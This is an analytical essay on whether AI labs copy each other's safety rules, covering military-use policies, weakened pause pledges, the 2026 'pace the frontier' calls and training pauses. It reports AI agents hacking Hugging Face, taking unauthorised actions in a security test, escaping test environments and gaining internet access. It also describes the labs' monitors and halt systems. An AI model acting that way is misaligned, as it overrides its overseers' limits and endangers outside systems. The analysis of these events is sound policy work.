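The labs' rules on military work are a second case of retreat. OpenAI moved first, in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies but still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. That June, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, which allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence but not designing weapons. In November, Meta opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors, although Llama's general rules banned military use. In February 2025, Google removed its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons from its AI Principles.

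Four companies relaxed their rules in thirteen months, at intervals of three to five months. This looks much like the threshold model, in which each departure makes the next one easier. Google's change is perhaps the best example. A large employee protest had led to its ban, so its managers had good reason to expect trouble if they lifted it, but less reason once three competitors had relaxed their own rules.

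But the American military was also a potential customer for all four companies. It had a great deal of money to spend on AI, and a company with a ban couldn't compete for most of it. Many politicians and executives also saw AI as part of a contest with China. These pressures would have affected every lab even if none had known what the others were doing. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies were seeking defence partnerships, as were xAI and Mistral. The institute's report quotes an xAI commitment to military work "without ideological constraints".

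Anthropic's behaviour in early 2026 is the strongest evidence that one lab's retreat doesn't automatically pull others along. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that merely followed its competitors would have had strong reason to accept, since others were eager for the work.

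That refusal is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in version 3.0 that a pause by one lab might make the world less safe because others would continue. The same argument could apply to the refusal, since the Pentagon could buy a less restricted model from a competitor. One possible reply is that Anthropic could lose a contract and stay at the frontier, whereas a long pause would threaten its position. Refusing also kept Anthropic out of work it considered wrong, which may have mattered to its staff and leaders even if it changed nothing else.

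The two limits Anthropic defended were also much narrower than a ban on military work. The institute's reviewers criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Asked about the company's possible role in one such strike, Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but maintained that the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. So Anthropic had moved a long way from its earlier position before it refused to go further.

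### Competition, politics and the law

Competition is the simplest explanation for the weaker pause pledges. As models approached the thresholds, each lab faced a growing chance that it would have to stop while its rivals continued. This explains why several leading labs added exceptions within about a year, and why they weakened their most demanding promise while adding many less demanding ones. They could have done so without copying each other's wording, although Anthropic's 2024 clause may have given OpenAI and Google DeepMind a convenient way to word their own exceptions.

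A law requiring every developer to pause at the same point would have removed most of the disadvantage of pausing, but Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", and every American lab could see the same political conditions. Williams and Freund reply that, if Anthropic believes the problem is one of collective action, it should campaign harder for regulation.

The laws that did pass may even have encouraged some weakening, because they made it riskier to promise too much. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months to match its legal obligations, and the EU Code requires a review at least once a year. Zhu found that 78% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings in revisions before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and 72% in revisions afterwards. The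 law didn't obviously cause more weakening overall, but it didn't prevent much of it either.

In its framework, Microsoft still promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, until it can. The pledge has no exception for what competitors do, although Microsoft does consider how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. G42's framework also had conditions for halting development when METR last checked, and G42 hasn't revised it since.

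This pattern fits competition better than imitation. Microsoft says many of its models are built for speed and efficiency rather than advanced abilities, and G42 isn't one of the leading developers. A pause pledge is easier for such companies to keep because they are less likely to have to carry it out. If labs were dropping their pledges mainly because Anthropic had made it respectable, these companies could have dropped theirs just as easily. However, G42 may have kept its pledge only because it hasn't looked at the document since February 2025.

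## Does one lab's tightening pull others along?

In 2026 several labs weakened their written promises to pause, but two labs paused some of their training and the leaders of four labs called for slower development.

If caution spreads from one lab to another, rivals should adopt similar rules after the first lab does, even when those rules slow them down or cost them money. They should also do so without having had an accident of their own or faced a government demand, since either could explain the change by itself.

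### Calls for a slowdown before September

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. The company warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*, a short article on a site for programmers, reports that OpenAI suggested a slowdown within days. Both companies said that any slowdown would need worldwide coordination, by methods that nobody had yet worked out, and this condition let them both carry on as before.

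A federal executive order may have prompted both posts. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that the Trump administration issued the order two days before Anthropic's post. The order directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as frontier models, so that the government could review them.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

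OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's statement of support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, tied the letter to the company's own research from June.

When the labs' leaders talked about "pacing" in September, they were using a term from the letter, which staff at several companies had already signed. OpenAI had also used the word in August to announce its training pause. The shared wording is therefore poor evidence that one lab took the idea from another.

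### Nine hours on 12 September

In early September, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how fast the company could safely go.

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September, Amodei published an essay on the same subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

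Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

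Anthropic committed itself to the first step straight away, whatever its rivals did.

The replies came quickly, according to Berkowitz. At 11 a.m., Elon Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right", which was a surprise because he had stayed out of the industry's recent joint calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

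Amodei's essay clearly prompted Musk, Altman and Hassabis to speak that day, since all three referred to him. It is much less clear whether the essay changed their minds. Altman had told Fortune the day before that safety was a reason to delay OpenAI's listing, and in July Hassabis had proposed an outside body to test frontier models. Amodei also cited Pachocki's post in the essay, so some of the influence ran from OpenAI to Anthropic. Musk is the most likely of the three to have changed his mind, but he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

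None of the three adopted a rule that day. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that they backed different ones over the next few days. OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require labs to admit outside evaluators. Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs test each other's models before release. Google was already discussing a standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI.

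At the end of September, leaders of six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the companies as Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, to keep them from hacking other systems, and to have an internal team check that the controls worked. The companies share these promises because the President presented the same document to all of them. The commitment also makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas Amodei had asked for coordinated limits.

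### What the labs actually changed

The table lists the main steps OpenAI and Anthropic took from August to early December, along with any similar step the other had already taken. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei in September, but neither is known to have announced a comparable pause or delay since.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Step | Earlier step by the other lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training | None announced |
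| About 1 September | Anthropic | Disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models | OpenAI's pause, though the two may have overlapped |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised evaluators employee-like access | None known |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Anthropic's summer pause |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Set out safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use to release | Anthropic's review before internal use, described in August |
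| 30 November | Anthropic | Delayed its next large training run and began a 14-day waiting period | OpenAI's pauses; none known for the waiting period |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed limits on capability for the whole industry | Amodei's call for legal thresholds, hours before |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Published a measure of its models' progress | OpenAI's figures from 22 November |

Only three of these are standing rules: Anthropic's access for evaluators, OpenAI's reviews and Anthropic's waiting period. The others are temporary stops, a proposal and a disclosure.

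### Two pauses in one summer

Anthropic was the second lab to reveal a training pause, two weeks after OpenAI, but it may not have been copying OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause followed two incidents of Anthropic's own, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The pause had already lasted several weeks when Anthropic disclosed it, and may well have started before OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI's example could still have made it easier for Anthropic to go public.

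The two companies' remedies were also similar. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Both asked METR to review what had happened. But both had also seen agents break out of tests and had traced part of the problem to reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Engineers who face the same failure are likely to build similar alarms even if they don't copy each other.

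OpenAI's second pause is a better test because its cause was specific to OpenAI. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If one lab's pause led others to pause, a rival should have stopped training around the same time, but none is known to have done so. However, rivals may not have heard about the incident until the pause was nearly over.

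OpenAI tightened its own rules after each scare. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It wanted this documentation to grow into safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. In October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how OpenAI had moved this training offline and set its strongest models to look for ways out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety requirements.

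These are real changes in how OpenAI works, and some of them slowed it down. But most of them followed an accident at OpenAI, so they would probably have happened without any example from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is harder to attribute to an accident. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific security incident or concern caused the delay. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety".

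Anthropic also gave up some of its research capacity. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees are moving from the teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work.

Each time Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the two companies' plans.

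The length of the wait makes a large difference to how much it slows a lab's research. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 84 days. Its capability researchers would go without their newest model for a sixth of the time under a 14-day wait and 71% of the time under a 60-day wait. Under a 90-day wait, each model would be out of date before they could use it. Copying Anthropic's version would put a rival at a fairly small disadvantage, but copying the version Amodei wants would put it at a large one unless everyone else did it too.

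Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether any other company would do the same. By 4 December, none was known to have adopted a waiting period or delayed a training run in response, but four days was hardly enough time for a lab to make such a decision. If OpenAI or Google takes either step in early 2027 without having had an accident of its own, that will be better evidence for the race to the top than anything that happened in 2026.

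Rivals have had longer to copy Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it introduced in February. No lab is known to have adopted them under that name, but Meta came close in April when it promised to publish detailed reports on new models. OpenAI's safety cases are also similar, since both they and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are structured arguments. The *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misaligned models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and supports each in turn. But OpenAI says that it took safety cases from other safety-critical industries, and names aviation and nuclear power as the standard it is working towards. That would explain the resemblance even if OpenAI did not copy Anthropic.

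### Influence in the other direction

Anthropic has acknowledged that OpenAI was ahead of it in assessing the risks of internal training and deployment. According to InfoQ, Anthropic says in a footnote to the 30 November essay that OpenAI began these assessments in the summer of 2026. Amodei's proposed law would require such an assessment whenever a lab starts training a new model or gives one to its own staff.

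The footnote shows that Anthropic knew about OpenAI's practice when it asked for something similar to become law, but not that Anthropic got the idea there. The August Risk Report already had a section on reviewing models before internal use, so both labs seem to have been working on this in the same months.

The exchange over how to measure progress is the best-documented case of one lab responding to another. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research AI was doing, how well people oversaw its agents, and how it divided its computing power. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for a different measure, perplexity. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he linked to Amodei's essay when he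 called for shared safety measures. He admitted that the perplexity figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −log *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. Pachocki put the average loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for later models. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the later models as someone choosing among fewer than about 2.2.

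Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits on this measure, each promising not to go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, made the general case for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up. The proposal appeared a few hours after Amodei's second essay. OpenAI could hardly have worked it out in that time, and the proposal drew on what Pachocki had written eight days before.

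Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and said that he was "responding in kind". A senior person at one lab has therefore said publicly that it disclosed something because a rival did. The disclosure was also a real concession, since labs rarely share this kind of data.

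But Kaplan didn't accept the limit. He argued that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of recent models' capability. Labs could game a cap on loss fairly easily, and the cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

This objection has some independent support. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading labs' own models.

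OpenAI's disclosure prompted a matching one within two weeks, but its proposed limit met with a counterargument. The labs had similarly shared the methods in their safety frameworks more readily than the restrictions.

### How a stricter rule is supposed to spread

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes hiring as one mechanism for the race to the top. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and claims that after a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in it. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

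This account is plausible, given how hard the labs compete for researchers and how many of their staff signed the July letter, but outsiders can't check it because Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice matters for hiring.

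Mowshowitz also objects, more seriously, that if Anthropic's safety practices aren't good enough, the race to the top could leave everyone worse off even when other labs copy them faithfully. Amodei says the race works better when Anthropic is the leading company, but concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Rivals therefore have to keep up with Anthropic's models as well as its safety practices.

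### Incidents, Congress and the standards body

The incidents are the most convincing common cause of the tightening. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems in the summer, and both labs paused afterwards. Amodei asked every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it. If others did, one lab's accident would have made them more cautious even if they didn't copy its policy.

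Pressure from Congress helps explain why the leaders agreed so publicly in September. The midterm elections were 51 days away when Berkowitz wrote about that Saturday. Legislators were pleading with the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Anthropic's delay came four weeks after the elections, so they explain it less easily, although Congress could still pass a law.

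The events of 12 September had little influence on the planned standards body. According to Rubio-Licht, who cites CNN, the talks were already under way by then and grew out of an essay Hassabis had published in July. He had proposed an American-led organisation similar to FINRA, and the three companies have kept that model. Google DeepMind can therefore reasonably claim to have led here, even though Anthropic got most of the attention in September. But the White House had also told the companies to agree on standards, so they didn't join only because Hassabis persuaded them.

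Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Someone also has to require labs to fix what the testers find. Without that requirement, the labs could all join the same body and keep making different decisions about their models.

### Do the labs want protection from rivals?

Some critics think the leading labs agree because the same rules would benefit them all. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, was already arguing with Amodei in August. In reply to Sacks, Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. On the night of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just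 another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their favour.

In a later, more specific criticism quoted by InfoQ, Sacks said that Anthropic's model bill covered any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, whereas today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Anthropic's figure also included later training, so a start-up that adapted a large open model might have to pay for audits and take in evaluators, which a big lab can afford much more easily.

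Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and doesn't oppose regulation, but he objects to Anthropic being the one to ask, since it was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's draft legislation added to the suspicion when it leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

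Amodei replies that Anthropic never meant to burden smaller companies and that the rules it supports apply only or mainly to frontier labs. In his November essay he also said that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. That answers the complaint about state law but not Sacks's complaint about the threshold, because a bill can cover small companies even if its sponsors don't intend it to.

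The labs' conduct only partly fits the critics' account. A company that wanted nothing but protection would ask for laws and wait for them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays that no law required, which is roughly what Sacks dared them to do. Still, a six-week delay is not a large sacrifice for a company near the front of the field.

Amodei doesn't expect setting an example to be enough. He argues that one careless company could endanger the public even if most others were cautious, and that the requirements must therefore become law.
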